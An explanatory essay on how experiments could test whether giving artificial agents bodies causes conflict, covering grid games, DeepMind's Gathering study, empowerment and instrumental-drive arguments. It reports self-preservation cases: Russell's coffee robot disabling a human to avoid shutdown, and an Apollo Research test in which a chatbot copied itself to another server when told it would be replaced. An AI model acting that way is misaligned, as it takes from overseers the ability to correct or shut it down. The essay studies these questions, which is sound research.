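# How experiments could test whether embodiment causes conflict between artificial agents

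## What is being asked when embodiment is called a cause of conflict?

Artificial agents are programs that observe a situation and choose actions to pursue a goal, without a person approving each step. When several of them share an environment, they sometimes obstruct, rob or disable one another. Researchers disagree about whether giving agents bodies makes such conflict more likely. Some expect a program without a body to be peaceful, because nothing can starve or kill it. Others expect agents that can be damaged to look after one another. Experiments could settle parts of this disagreement if the agents being compared differ only in their bodies, which is hard to arrange.

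Suppose two agents live on a grid of squares, and one square yields food. On each turn an agent can move, eat, wait, or fire a beam that freezes the other for ten turns. The two eat side by side for a while. Then one of them fires, and eats alone until the other thaws. Why did it fire? At least six answers fit what happened:

- It was hungry. Its energy falls every turn and only food restores it.
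- It could die, and it fired before the other agent could.
- There was too little food for two. This could hold for agents with no hunger at all, if food merely scored points.
- It had a grudge: the other agent had frozen it earlier, and it could recognise the culprit.
- The game offered a beam, and using the beam paid.
- Its instructions told it to win at any price.

Only hunger and the threat of death come from having a body. An agent is embodied when it is part of the environment it acts in, so that events there can change its ability to sense, decide or act. Embodiment comes in degrees, and the beam already makes both agents slightly embodied. "Adding a body" to the grid will therefore mean adding permanent death and energy that runs down.

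Loukides (2017), in *Artificial intelligence*, defended the fifth answer. He discussed a real game of this sort from the AI laboratory DeepMind, in which agents gather virtual apples and can briefly disable each other with a laser. He thought that the shooting showed nothing, since agents will shoot in a game that permits and rewards it. He is right about a single attack, but his argument doesn't explain why the same agents with the same laser might shoot often in one version of a game and rarely in another. An experiment on bodies has to measure differences of that kind.

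### Two kinds of agent, and what counts as conflict

The plausibility of each explanation depends on the kind of agent. A reinforcement-learning agent learns its behaviour from a numerical reward, usually starting with no knowledge, and has not been trained on writing about famine or revenge. If it fires a weapon, it does so because firing led to more reward during training or because it is still trying actions at random. A language-model agent uses a large language model, trained on a huge amount of human writing, to choose actions based on a text description of its situation. It may fire because firing serves its goal, or because hungry characters with weapons tend to fire in the stories people write.

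For language-model agents, the wording of the instructions is therefore a serious alternative to embodiment as an explanation for conflict. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) describes a test by Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI models, in which a chatbot learned that it would be replaced and copied itself to another server. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had told an audience about such a case as evidence that these systems want to survive. But Apollo had instructed the chatbot to achieve its goal at all cost and told it that nothing else mattered, and a planted email explained how the copying could work. The chatbot may still have had some tendency to preserve itself, but nobody can tell from a test that included those instructions.

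Conflict also needs a definition that doesn't decide the question in advance. If it meant only injury, agents without bodies would be peaceful by definition. Here it means action that blocks, damages or takes from another agent. An agent that stands in the only doorway to keep another from the food is in conflict with that agent, even though neither is hurt. An agent that eats quickly and leaves nothing has failed to share, which is a different outcome and should be recorded separately.

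Many experiments use a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. The grid becomes a social dilemma with suitable payoffs. Suppose each agent scores 3 points if neither fires and 1 point if both do, and if only one fires, it scores 5 and its victim scores 0. An agent that fires then scores 5 instead of 3 if its neighbour doesn't fire, and 1 instead of 0 if its neighbour does. Firing is the better choice either way, so two agents that reason like this end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3. The payoffs give both agents a reason to fire without representing hunger, injury or death.

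### Where the motive to fight might come from

The case for peaceful machines starts from the origin of human aggression. In Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019), the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured it, and that in primates intelligence became a tool for social dominance. They argued that AI systems never went through that selection, so their intelligence can serve whatever goal people choose. The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar argument in Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots* (2018). He wrote that being clever is different from wanting something, and that the human desire to beat rivals and accumulate resources came from a competitive evolutionary process that a designed machine would not go through.

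Neither text is about bodies. By LeCun, Zador and Pinker's argument, a designed robot with a battery and a breakable arm would be no more aggressive than a chess program, while bodiless programs that had competed and reproduced over many generations might be aggressive. The claim that agents without bodies lack a motive to fight needs a further premise, that bodies give agents needs and fears. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo came close to this premise when he told Quanta Magazine that an AI would need a body to care about its survival. He was using "body" to mean an organisation of mutually dependent parts that can fail and must keep itself going. But he was talking about caring, not fighting, and his example is a robot that turns down a trip to Mars because the trip is too risky.

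The main opposing view is that the motive for conflict comes from an agent's goals. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless something explicitly counteracts the tendency. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gave the example of a robot that values only winning chess games. It can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to stop anyone who would unplug it. More computing power and money would help it win, so it also has a reason to get them from others, by trade or theft. The robot has these reasons without feeling hunger or fear. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a mathematical model of the argument about resources, in which agents trade and cooperate only while that gets them more than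 force would.

LeCun, Zador and the computer scientist Stuart Russell debated this point publicly after the essay appeared, in an exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human may switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. He argued that the robot's best plan includes pressing the button, however small the chance that the human will switch it off. Zador replied that attacking people invites retaliation. LeCun replied that any competent designer would write safeguards into the objective, and added that goals adopted only as a means to another goal drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in ones.

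A little arithmetic shows where they differ. Let the coffee be worth 1, and let *p* be the chance that the human stops the robot if it leaves the human alone. Leaving the human alone is then worth 1 − *p*. Attacking removes that threat but brings a chance *r* that retaliation stops the robot, and a penalty *h* for harming someone, if the objective contains one. Add *g* for whatever the robot gains by taking the victim's resources. Attacking is worth 1 − *r* + *g* − *h*, so the robot attacks when

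*p* + *g* > *r* + *h*.

Russell's example sets *g*, *r* and *h* to zero, which leaves *p* > 0, and his conclusion follows. Zador's objection amounts to saying that *r* is large, and LeCun's to saying that *h* is large. Both are claims about which robots people will build and where, which Russell's mathematics doesn't address.

The inequality also shows how having a body affects the decision to attack. An agent that nothing can stop has *p* = 0 and *r* = 0. It has no reason to defend itself, but it still has a reason to take things, and it attacks whenever *g* exceeds *h*. Omohundro's chess robot and Russell's coffee robot both have an off switch, so both are vulnerable in the sense that events in the environment can reduce their ability to keep functioning. Their cases show that self-defence doesn't require a survival instinct, but not that it can arise without vulnerability. Making an agent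 vulnerable raises both *p* and *r*, which gives it a reason to strike first and a reason to avoid fights. Which reason is stronger depends on the values in the inequality.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, rejects this whole style of reasoning. She told Quanta Magazine that people asked to get a cup of coffee do not start amassing resources and disabling everyone who might stop them, and she sees no reason to assume that intelligence works that way in machines. Her objection is stronger against predictions about language models, which nobody built to maximize a number over the long term, than against predictions about reinforcement-learning agents, whose training pushes them towards doing so.

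A third group of researchers expects vulnerability to help. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) proposed robots that keep their own internal states within safe limits, as living bodies regulate temperature. They suggested that such a robot might gain a source of motivation and something like feelings, and so begin to care about what it does. They did not assume that it would also care about others. In passages quoted in Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they expected these robots to be safe provided that they also had empathy, through an obligatory link between a robot's own feelings and those of others. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) argued that shared vulnerability and mortality can themselves lead to care, but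 granted that agents may restrict one another when each treats the other's gain as its own loss.

Applied to the two agents on the grid, the views give different forecasts.

| View | If both agents gain a body | If both agents lose their bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Bodies supply the motive (the extended form of LeCun, Zador and Pinker) | Attacks appear or become more common | Attacks nearly stop, even when food is short |
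| Almost any goal supplies the motive (Omohundro) | Little change, unless the body adds to what the agents need or can lose | Attacks continue as long as food serves the goal |
| Shared vulnerability supports care (Man and Damasio, given empathy) | Attacks become rarer, and agents help each other at some cost | Help disappears and attacks may rise |

A drop in attacks after both agents gain a body would not show that they care about each other, because fear of retaliation would also reduce attacks. To separate the two, an experimenter could let one agent attack without risk of retaliation. An agent that had held back only out of fear would then attack, while one that cared would still hold back. The help in the last row is also useful evidence of care, because fear of retaliation gives an agent no reason to give food away.

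### What it takes to call the body a cause

Saying that the body caused the attacks means that attacks would have been more or less frequent if the body had been different and everything else had stayed the same. An experimenter can test this by intervening, which means setting whether the agents have a body instead of waiting to see which ones do. If A(body) is the share of runs with an attack when the experimenter gives both agents a body, and A(no body) is the share when the experimenter gives neither one, then the effect of the body is A(body) − A(no body). The runs without the body are a proper control group only if they match the other runs in every other respect.

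Comparing robots from one laboratory with chatbots from another fails this test, since the two differ in goals, training, available actions and much else. Each of these differences is a confounder, meaning that it varies along with embodiment and could itself produce the observed difference in conflict. Medical trials usually address this problem by assigning treatments at random, so that the sicker patients don't all end up in one group. Random assignment is easy with software, because the experimenter can run the same program as often as needed and randomly choose which runs get the body.

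Random assignment cannot separate the effects of factors that the treatment changes together. Suppose that attacks rise from 10 runs in 100 to 40 when the agents on the grid are given energy that runs down and a death that is final. The agents now need more food, so the same supply has become scarce (scarcity is too little of a resource for all agents to reach their goals). Killing the other agent removes a competitor permanently, whereas freezing it removed it for only ten turns, so an attack brings a greater advantage. If the agents are language models, the prompt may now contain the words "starve" and "die". Each of these changes could raise the number of attacks by itself, so each needs its own control. Bodiless agents with a smaller food supply would show the effect of scarcity alone. Agents that read about starvation in a game where nothing enforces it would show the effect of the words.

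Someone who thinks bodies cause conflict by creating needs could fairly object that a control matching the extra demand for food removes the effect under study. Asking whether embodiment causes conflict therefore involves two questions. The first is whether a body changes the amount of conflict by any route, and the right test for that is a plain comparison of agents with and without bodies. The second is whether a body has any effect that an equally large need without a body would not have. Omohundro's view is compatible with a large effect in the plain comparison. It is challenged only if the difference remains once needs and stakes are equal.

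Factors can also depend on each other. The figures below are invented, and give the number of runs in 100 that contain an attack.

| | Plenty of food | Too little food |
|---|---|---|
| No body | 5 | 20 |
| Body | 5 | 50 |

Having a body makes no difference to the number of attacks when food is plentiful, but adds 30 when food is scarce. Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other, and the size of this interaction is 30 − 0 = 30. Two experimenters could therefore measure correctly and still reach opposite conclusions about whether bodies are harmless, if one tested only well-fed agents and the other only hungry ones. Man and Damasio also propose an interaction. They expect good behaviour from vulnerability combined with empathy, so adding vulnerability alone and observing more fighting would not test their proposal.

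### Necessary, sufficient or contributing

"Bodies cause conflict" can mean at least three things, and different evidence bears on each.

The claim that embodiment causes conflict can mean three things. It can mean that a body is necessary for conflict, as people assert when they say that software has nothing to fight over. One clear case of bodiless agents blocking or robbing each other refutes this. It can mean that a body is sufficient, so that embodied agents will come into conflict whatever else is true of them. Hardly anyone defends this, and one peaceful pair of embodied agents refutes it. Or it can mean that a body raises the rate of conflict in some range of settings. No single case can establish or refute this, because it is a claim about the difference between two frequencies, which takes many runs with and without the body to estimate.

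Writers on this subject easily shift between meanings of "cause". Omohundro's argument, if sound, suggests that conflict does not require embodiment, but embodiment could still make conflict more common. Agents might fight without bodies and fight twice as much with them. LeCun's remark that derived goals are weaker than built-in ones fits this well, since a hard-wired hunger could add to a motive that was already present. The same distinction applies to claims about peace. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) called artificially vulnerable, fully empathic AI necessary to prevent sociopathic robots, which is a stronger claim than saying it would help. A robot that nothing could hurt but that reliably treated others well would be a counterexample, though vulnerability might still make good behaviour more likely.

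The claim about rates is the most worth testing, but it means little without a description of the setting. In the invented table, the body adds 15 attacks per 100 runs if food is short in half of the runs and 27 if food is short in 90% of them, even though the agents and the body are the same.

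## Which parts of embodiment can be varied on their own?

The invented table had one row for agents with a body and one for agents without. Before anyone can run that comparison, they have to decide which rules apply only to agents with a body, and researchers use the word "body" to mean very different things. Riegler (2002), in *When is a cognitive system embodied?*, complained that nobody seemed able to define embodiment in a way that excluded trivial cases, such as merely sitting in a complicated environment.

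A year later, Ziemke (2003), in *What's that Thing Called Embodiment?*, sorted existing definitions into six types. The broadest requires only that a system and its environment can disturb each other. It includes a granite outcrop in Antarctica, because the wind acts on the rock and the rock diverts the wind. Historical embodiment also requires that past encounters have shaped the system. Software can be embodied in either of these ways. Physical embodiment excludes software but includes chairs and tables. Organismoid embodiment requires a body with roughly the form and senses of an organism, such as a humanoid robot's, and organismic embodiment requires a living body. Social embodiment concerns the role of posture and facial expressions in interactions between people, which Ziemke treats as largely a separate matter.

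*Embodiment and Computational Creativity* (Guckelsberger, Kantosalo and colleagues, 2021) added virtual embodiment, in which a simulated body and a simulated environment act on each other. The two agents on the grid have bodies of this kind. The review covered 36 papers on creative machines that used the word "embodiment" seriously, and in seven of them the reviewers couldn't identify any type of embodiment.

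One laboratory might put a chatbot into a humanoid shell while another gives a simulated agent an energy level that runs down. Both could report a finding about "embodiment", but the findings would be unrelated. Experiments on conflict therefore need a definition of embodiment that specifies what can happen to an agent, divided into features that can be switched on one at a time.

### From a decision process to a mortal agent

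Christov-Moore and colleagues, who expect shared vulnerability to lead to care, supply such a definition. They start from the partially observable Markov decision process, the usual description of an agent's situation in reinforcement learning. The environment is always in some state. The agent receives an observation that reveals only part of that state, and chooses an action. The state and the action together fix the probabilities of the next state. Inside the agent, sensors turn the state into an observation, a policy turns the observation into an intention, and actuators turn the intention into an action:

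state → observation → intention → action → next state

In most simulations, the sensors, the policy's basic machinery and the actuators lie outside the environment, so nothing that happens on the grid can blur an agent's vision or make it move right when it chooses left. Christov-Moore and colleagues call an agent *sensitive* to a state if that state changes its sensors, policy or actuators. The freezing beam, for example, changes the actuators. Their own example is an agent that must keep collecting a resource to see clearly.

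They grant that an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent is already sensitive to a small degree, because rewards from the environment alter its policy. The control group in an experiment on embodiment will therefore never be completely bodiless. The experimenter has to define each group's treatment by listing which states can alter which functions.

A *terminal state* is one that an agent cannot leave by any action. Reinforcement learning researchers have long used the term for the end of an episode, as when an agent falls off a cliff and the program resets everything so that it can try again. Christov-Moore and colleagues insist that such a reset is not death. They call an agent *mortal* if it faces terminal states in which it cannot continue and cannot be rescued by an outside restart.

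The difference can reverse which choice is best for an agent. Suppose an agent earns 1 point a turn and has 100 turns left. Food worth 5 points lies at the edge of a cliff, and the agent has a 10% chance of falling after eating it. If a fall ends all the agent's remaining turns, the expected loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10 points, so the agent should not eat. If a fall only sends the agent back to the start and wastes 3 turns, the expected loss is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 points, so the agent should eat.

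Many games lie between these cases. Death ends the agent's scoring for that episode, but the same learner then plays thousands more episodes and keeps what it learned from each death. A learner with only one life can't learn to avoid a cliff by falling off it. An experimenter who wants mortal learning agents therefore has to either train them with resets and then observe a single life without resets, or tell them in advance what would kill them.

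Three more terms describe how close an agent is to a terminal state. Its *integrity* is its ability to avoid terminal states, given its current sensors, actuators and policy. Its *health* is the probability that it will keep that ability over some period. Its *vulnerability* is the extent to which changes to its parts make a terminal state more likely. If an intact agent has a 95% chance of lasting 100 turns and one with a broken wheel has a 70% chance, the broken wheel lowers health by 25 percentage points. An agent whose health is easily reduced in this way is highly vulnerable.

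Taken strictly, this definition means that an agent that cannot die cannot be vulnerable. Christov-Moore and colleagues also give a looser version, on which an agent is vulnerable if disturbances easily shrink the set of futures still open to it. Experiments need the looser version because it allows vulnerability and mortality to be varied separately. For example, an immortal agent is still vulnerable if hits can cripple it. An agent that has a 1% chance of dying each turn, whatever it or anyone else does, is mortal but not vulnerable if no other event can make its position worse.

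The last term, *empowerment*, measures how much an agent's actions can influence what happens to it. In the form that information theorists use,

*E*(*s*) = max *I*(*A*; *S*′ | *s*),

where *s* is the present state, *A* is a sequence of actions, *S*′ is what the agent senses afterwards, and *I* measures in bits how much the actions tell about the result. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing the actions. When chance plays no part, as Guckelsberger and Polani (2014), in *Effects of Anticipation in Individually Motivated Behaviour on Survival and Control*, note, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. An agent that can step to any of four squares has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a dead end with two possible outcomes it has 1 bit. A dead agent has one outcome whatever it does, and log₂ 1 = 0. An agent that maximises empowerment will therefore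 tend to avoid death even if nobody rewards it for surviving.

### The path from survival to care

Christov-Moore and colleagues use these definitions to argue roughly as follows. An agent that drifts towards death unless it acts must act to stay alive. The best way to survive for a long time in an unpredictable world is to keep many options open, which means maximising empowerment. Other agents can widen or narrow those options. Agents that coordinate can reach futures that none could reach alone, so a far-sighted agent has reason to protect the abilities of the others. Eventually it may treat reliable partners as an extension of itself, because it has no sharp boundary between self and world, only parts of the world that it can predict and control more or less well.

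The step from "others affect my options" to "I should protect theirs" is weak. In a world with two agents and eight rooms, let each agent's empowerment be the base-2 logarithm of the number of rooms it can enter. An agent has 2 bits of empowerment if the two divide the rooms equally and 3 bits if it locks the other out, so maximising its own empowerment favours locking the other out.

If we add eight rooms whose doors open only when both agents push, an agent that shares can enter its own four rooms and the eight new ones, which gives log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits. Sharing now beats locking the other out, although neither agent's mortality has changed. But an agent strong enough to hold the other captive and make it push the doors gets even more: all sixteen rooms, or 4 bits. It would protect only the captive's ability to push.

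Christov-Moore and colleagues respond to the worry about zero-sum settings by arguing that restricting others is "frequently maladaptive" in open-ended worlds, since it reduces everyone's future options. That may well be true of many worlds, but it depends on how many tasks need two agents, which the conditions of embodiment don't determine. The idea of an extended self doesn't rule out restricting others either. If an agent treats whatever it can reliably predict as part of itself, it could make a partner predictable by holding it captive.

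*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) simulates agents with this drive. (Daniel Polani also co-wrote the framework.) An elastic tendon joins the tips of two pendulums, and each agent can turn only its own hinge. Each agent acts to maximise its empowerment, meaning its influence over its own angle, looking 1.3 seconds ahead. When one motor was much stronger, that agent tended to swing upright and hold the weaker one back through the tendon. When the motors were of similar strength, both agents could get upright together, but each generally had less empowerment than the dominant agent in an unequal pair. In this simulation, the drive seems to produce cooperation when neither agent can dominate the other.

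In another version of the simulation, the right-hand agent maximised the left-hand agent's empowerment. The left-hand agent could then get upright with motors that were too weak to lift it when both agents were selfish. So one agent could help the other, but the help came from an objective that the experimenters had chosen.

These pendulums can't be damaged or die, and their 1.3-second horizon is short, so the simulation doesn't refute a prediction about mortal agents that plan far ahead. The mathematics may also bias the result towards dominance, because another agent's actions enter the formula only as noise that interferes with one's own control. The simulation does show that the drive alone is not enough to produce care.

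Guckelsberger and Polani's earlier simulation did include death. Three agents share a store that holds at most 12 units of food. An agent is satisfied, in need or dead. Eating takes 2 units, and an agent that goes two rounds without eating dies permanently. Each agent knows these rules, chooses the action with the highest expected empowerment, and starts with an assumption about whether the others are greedy or sparing. When food was plentiful, the agents mostly ate greedily. When it became slightly scarce, they turned cautious, and those that assumed the others were sparing began to skip meals once the store ran low. In some conditions of severe scarcity, this assumption also kept more agents alive halfway through the run.

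The agents held back under a real threat of death, but each was saving the store for its own later use, not out of consideration for the others. They couldn't attack or feed one another, so the simulation can't show what they would have done with a weapon. It does raise a problem for the part of the argument that relies on long horizons. Under severe scarcity, agents that looked far ahead sometimes concluded that every course of action ended in death. Their empowerment then fell to zero whatever they did, so they no longer preferred to stay alive. Looking further ahead therefore sometimes weakened the drive to survive when conflict seems most likely.

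Game designers have used empowerment to produce hostility on purpose. In *New And Surprising Ways To Be Mean* (2018), a computer-controlled character becomes a convincing adversary by maximising its own empowerment and minimising the player's. A character intended to help the player would maximise both. *A quantitative study of interactions* reports testing such characters on 120 game maps. The hostile setting lowered the other player's score compared with a character that acted at random, but supportive behaviour did not emerge. One game is weak evidence, but it suggests that hindering someone is easier to specify than helping them.

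The framework paper reports no experiment of its own but cites two results in support. In one, an agent whose representation of its situation included a pet's states gave up some of its own freedom of movement so that the pet could move more. In the other, by Yoshida and Man, agents cared for a partner only when the partner's needs counted among their own. Both results fit the view that care requires a link between one agent's goals and another's condition, which is close to what Man and Damasio assumed when they made safety depend on empathy. Christov-Moore and colleagues leave to future work how empowerment-maximising agents behave in competitive settings.

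### A list of switches

Whether or not the argument about care holds, the definitions turn "give it a body" into rules that a programmer can write. Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest many such rules for simulations. An experimenter can weaken a motor as it wears, make the sharpness of vision depend on stored energy, disable joints at random, or cut the number of computing steps an agent gets when it overheats.

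The table does the same for the two agents on the grid. These rules all create functional embodiment, meaning bodily properties that the environment enforces regardless of what the agent has read about itself. Telling a language model that it has a body is narrative embodiment, whether or not a rule enforces the description, and counts as a separate treatment.

| Component | Rule that adds it | Rule that removes it | What else changes |
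|---|---|---|---|
| Location and exclusive space | Each agent occupies one square, no two share a square, and an agent eats only where it stands | Agents pick food anywhere on the map and never get in each other's way | Distance costs time, agents know mainly their own surroundings, and standing still can block someone |
| Local sensing | An agent sees only squares within three steps | Every agent sees the whole map | Agents know less, memory becomes more useful, and an attacker can arrive unseen |
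| Running costs | Energy falls by 1 each turn, and an agent at zero cannot move until another feeds it | Energy stays constant and food only scores points | Demand for food rises, so the same supply may become scarce, and waiting becomes expensive |
| Damage that impairs action | After a hit, one move in four fails until the agent repairs itself | A hit costs points and leaves movement alone | The victim gathers less, so a hit weakens a competitor, and repair becomes a new need |
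| Irreversible death | After three hits the agent never acts again, and nobody resets it | After three hits the agent sits out ten turns and returns | The agent's future gets shorter, a competitor disappears, repeated dealings end, and the run yields fewer turns to observe |
| Inability to be copied or restored | One instance runs, and nobody keeps a saved copy | The program saves the agent every turn and restarts it from the last save after a loss | Memories and reputation can vanish with the agent, whereas extra copies could compete for the same food |
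| Sensing one's own state | Energy and damage readings appear among the agent's observations | Energy and damage work as before, but the agent gets no readings | The agent has more information to plan with, and a language model also reads more words about bodies |

The last column lists the confounders that each switch introduces. Sometimes a second rule separates a component from its side effect. For example, location usually limits what an agent knows, but an experimenter can place agents on squares and still show them the whole map. If they fight more than agents without a location, limited knowledge can't be the reason. The experimenter can also do the reverse and limit agents without a location to reports about a small, changing part of the map.

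Death is harder to separate from the shorter future it brings, but this can be done with reinforcement-learning agents, which usually discount later rewards by a fixed factor per turn. An immortal agent that values each turn at 99% of the one before plans exactly like an agent that values all turns equally but has a 1% chance of dying each turn. This holds as long as no agent's actions can change the chance of death and death itself carries no reward or penalty. The experimenter can therefore shorten an immortal agent's horizon without making it mortal. If it attacks as often as the mortal agents do, the shorter horizon is enough to explain their attacks. Language-model agents have no discount factor to set. The nearest equivalent is to give the whole game the same chance of ending each turn, but this also stops every other agent from playing.

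Some components need others to have any effect. An agent can't sense its energy level unless it has energy to lose. Death needs a cause, such as hunger, injury or a lottery, and the cause determines what agents can do to avoid it. Other agents are no threat to an agent's survival if death comes only by lottery, but they are the only threat if it comes only from hits. Switching seven components on or off gives 2⁷ = 128 combinations, but many are meaningless or identical to a simpler one.

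One row describes an agent that can't be restored, which is unusual for software. Programs are easy to copy and restore, so an agent is unrestorable only if people choose not to restore it. Christov-Moore and colleagues define death from the agent's own standpoint, as a state in which its ability to act or recover falls to zero. Experimenters would still need to consider which backups the agent knows about, because an agent with a backup it doesn't know about should act like a mortal one until it is first restored.

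### Is a body more than a set of switches?

Many philosophers and biologists would say that the table leaves out embodiment itself. The enactive approach treats cognition as something a living body does to keep itself in existence, and the body as an ongoing activity. *Enaction for QBists* (2024) describes this activity as making the material that carries it on. The human body replaces some 330 billion cells a day, and it would cease to exist if this process stopped. On this account a robot has no body, because its parts persist whether or not it does anything.

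Ziemke credits the biologist Jakob von Uexküll with the idea that people build machines inwards from finished parts, whereas organisms grow outwards from a whole. If he was right, nobody can create embodiment by giving an agent a need for energy, then vulnerability to damage, then the possibility of death. An energy counter that falls by 1 each turn has little in common with metabolism except that food raises it. Adding the counter leaves the agent's program unchanged, and nothing about the program depends on the counter until a rule makes it.

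*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) makes the related claim that a body's physical limits and metabolic demands are part of what intelligence consists of. On that view, an experimenter who removes those demands changes the mind itself rather than just relieving it of a burden. The paper leaves open whether AI systems developed with plentiful computing power lack something essential or are a different kind of intelligence.

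A more mathematical version comes from dynamical systems theory. *The Dynamically Extended Mind* (2013) reports that a simulated agent's artificial nervous system is a qualitatively different system when coupled to a body and an environment than when it runs alone. Because the coupling is nonlinear, the effect of changing one part depends on what the other parts are doing. The paper concludes that agent and environment form a single system that doesn't decompose into the two.

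This last argument is correct about an experiment that measures seven effects separately and adds them up. If damage alone adds 4 attacks per 100 runs, death alone adds 3, and the two together add 20, then the sum of the separate effects misses 13 attacks. Those 13 are the interaction between the two rules, and the separate figures are still correct measurements of what each rule did alone in that setting. Nonlinear coupling therefore makes it necessary, not impossible, to test components together as well as singly. In fact, *The Dynamically Extended Mind* relies on such a comparison, with the same nervous system in a body and out of one.

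The enactive objection is right that nothing in the table makes an agent alive. If experiments showed that upkeep, damage and death had no effect on attacks, an enactivist could still hold that living bodies produce conflict, or care. Guckelsberger and colleagues respect this limit in their typology. They allow that physical artificial systems might one day have organismic embodiment, but they rule out simulated ones because a simulated body faces no real threat to its existence.

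A researcher who tests how agents' need for energy affects conflict needn't claim to have tested embodiment as a whole, though. The finding would be that a certain kind of agent attacks more often in a certain game when its energy runs low. That is narrower than most claims about embodiment and conflict, but it is still informative, because people who make those claims usually cite hunger, injury and fear of death to explain why a body should matter. Guckelsberger and colleagues likewise recommend that studies of creativity vary one specific kind of embodiment. They found no study in their field that had measured such an effect in a way that generalised.

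If only self-producing organisms have bodies, as the strict view holds, then no present-day robot has one, and there are no cases to support either the claim that embodiment makes artificial agents violent or the claim that it makes them kind. Christov-Moore and colleagues borrow from the same tradition but avoid this problem by defining sensitivity, vulnerability and mortality so that a simulated agent can have them.

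Simulation still leaves room for the suspicion that the designer built the surprising behaviour into the environment, which Guckelsberger and colleagues observe is easier to counter with a physical body. On the grid, the experimenter makes one move in four fail after a hit, and this choice determines how much an attacker gains from slowing a competitor. If only one move in forty failed, damage might have no measurable effect. Experiments on damage therefore need to test several strengths of it.

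## Does conflict over resources need a body?

Two programs can pursue the same thing without being hungry, even though hunger seems the obvious motive for the fights over food between the agents on the grid. Whether pursuing the same thing gives programs a reason to fight depends partly on scarcity and partly on rivalry. A good or goal is rival when one agent's use or success prevents another's.

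Suppose two programs without bodies could use time on the same computer, which has ten hours available. Each program could use all ten, so together they could use twice what is available. The table shows what happens under three scoring rules, and the last column repeats the calculation with twenty hours.

| What earns points | Even split of 10 hours | Gain from seizing all 10 | Gain from seizing everything when there are 20 |
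|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point per hour used, up to 10 | 5 points each | 5 | 0 |
| 10 points for a finished job, which takes 10 hours | 0 points each | 10 | 0 |
| 10 points for using more hours than the other program | 0 points each | 10 | 10 |

If every hour earns a point, the two programs can split the ten hours evenly and earn 5 points each. If only finished jobs count, an even split wastes all ten hours because neither program finishes its job. The programs could instead toss a coin for all the hours, which would also earn each of them 5 points on average. But the loser of the toss gets nothing and would gain 10 points by breaking the agreement, while a program that had shared the hours in the first case would gain only 5.

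In the first two rows, doubling the supply removes the motive to seize hours. In the last row the motive remains, because only one program can have more than the other. So an experimenter who doubles the food and still sees attacks can't yet conclude that the agents' bodies are the cause, because their goals may conflict at any level of supply.

### Apples and a beam

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) designed Gathering, the game Loukides wrote about, in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. Two reinforcement-learning agents move around a grid and collect apples. Each apple earns 1 point and grows back after a set time. An agent can fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the other player for a fixed period. Neither agent gains or loses points from a hit, so the only benefit of shooting is being able to collect apples without competition while the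 other agent is gone.

Leibo and colleagues varied how long the apples took to grow back and how long a time-out lasted. They trained agents for 40 million steps under each combination and measured how often the agents fired while both agents were in play. Agents trained with scarce apples or long time-outs fired more often than those trained with plentiful apples or short time-outs. When apples grew back faster than one agent could pick them, being alone gave no advantage, and the agents did not learn to attack.

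These agents had positions and a limited view of the map, but no hunger, injury or death. All of that stayed the same when the apple supply changed, so the extra shooting under scarcity can't have come from a change in their bodies. But scarcity may have encouraged shooting in two ways. It made a rival's absence more valuable, and it left agents waiting for apples to grow back, when they lost nothing by spending a turn aiming at an opponent.

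The effect of changing the time-out is harder to interpret. A longer time-out makes both agents more vulnerable, since the same two hits disable them for longer. Lengthening it was the closest the study came to changing a body, and it increased shooting. But it also gave the shooter more time alone with the apples. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could have a scripted stand-in collect the missing agent's usual share of apples. If longer time-outs still led to more shooting, the agents would probably be firing to avoid being hit.

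The study also varied how much weight agents gave to later rewards. Those that gave them more weight attacked more readily, because a hit pays off only after the rival has gone. Mortality shortens an agent's future, which by itself should make agents in Gathering *less* likely to shoot. If adding death to the game increased attacks, the shorter future would therefore be a poor explanation.

Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but made them hunt alone less often in Wolfpack. In Wolfpack, two agents hunt a moving prey, and when one catches it, any agent close enough shares in a reward that is larger if both are there. Leibo and colleagues argued that in both games, larger networks helped agents learn the harder behaviour. Hitting a moving opponent is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone.

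A bodily rule can also change which behaviors are hard to learn. If damage makes one move in four fail, aiming becomes harder, and agents may attack less often for that reason alone.

### Did the agents fight because someone armed them?

Loukides concluded that people who don't want software to shoot should build software that can't. He also predicted that a computer would shoot only when shooting helped it win, and never because it was scared or having fun. The Gathering results are consistent with that prediction. But the agents had the beam in every version of the game, so having it can't explain why they fired more when apples were scarce.

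Armed agents don't always fight, either. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, gave a larger group of agents a beam that removed its target from the game for 25 steps. Apples grew back only near other apples, and faster where there were more of them, so a patch that the agents stripped bare stayed bare until the game restarted.

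At first the agents wandered at random, collected plenty of apples and learned not to use the beam, which brought them nothing. After about 900 games they picked apples so efficiently that they stripped the map, and at the low point they collected less than half as many as when they moved at random. Once apples were very scarce, the agents learned that removing a rival left more for themselves. They gradually began to attack when apples were more plentiful too. The harvest recovered at the same time, because some agents were always out of the game and the apples had time to grow back.

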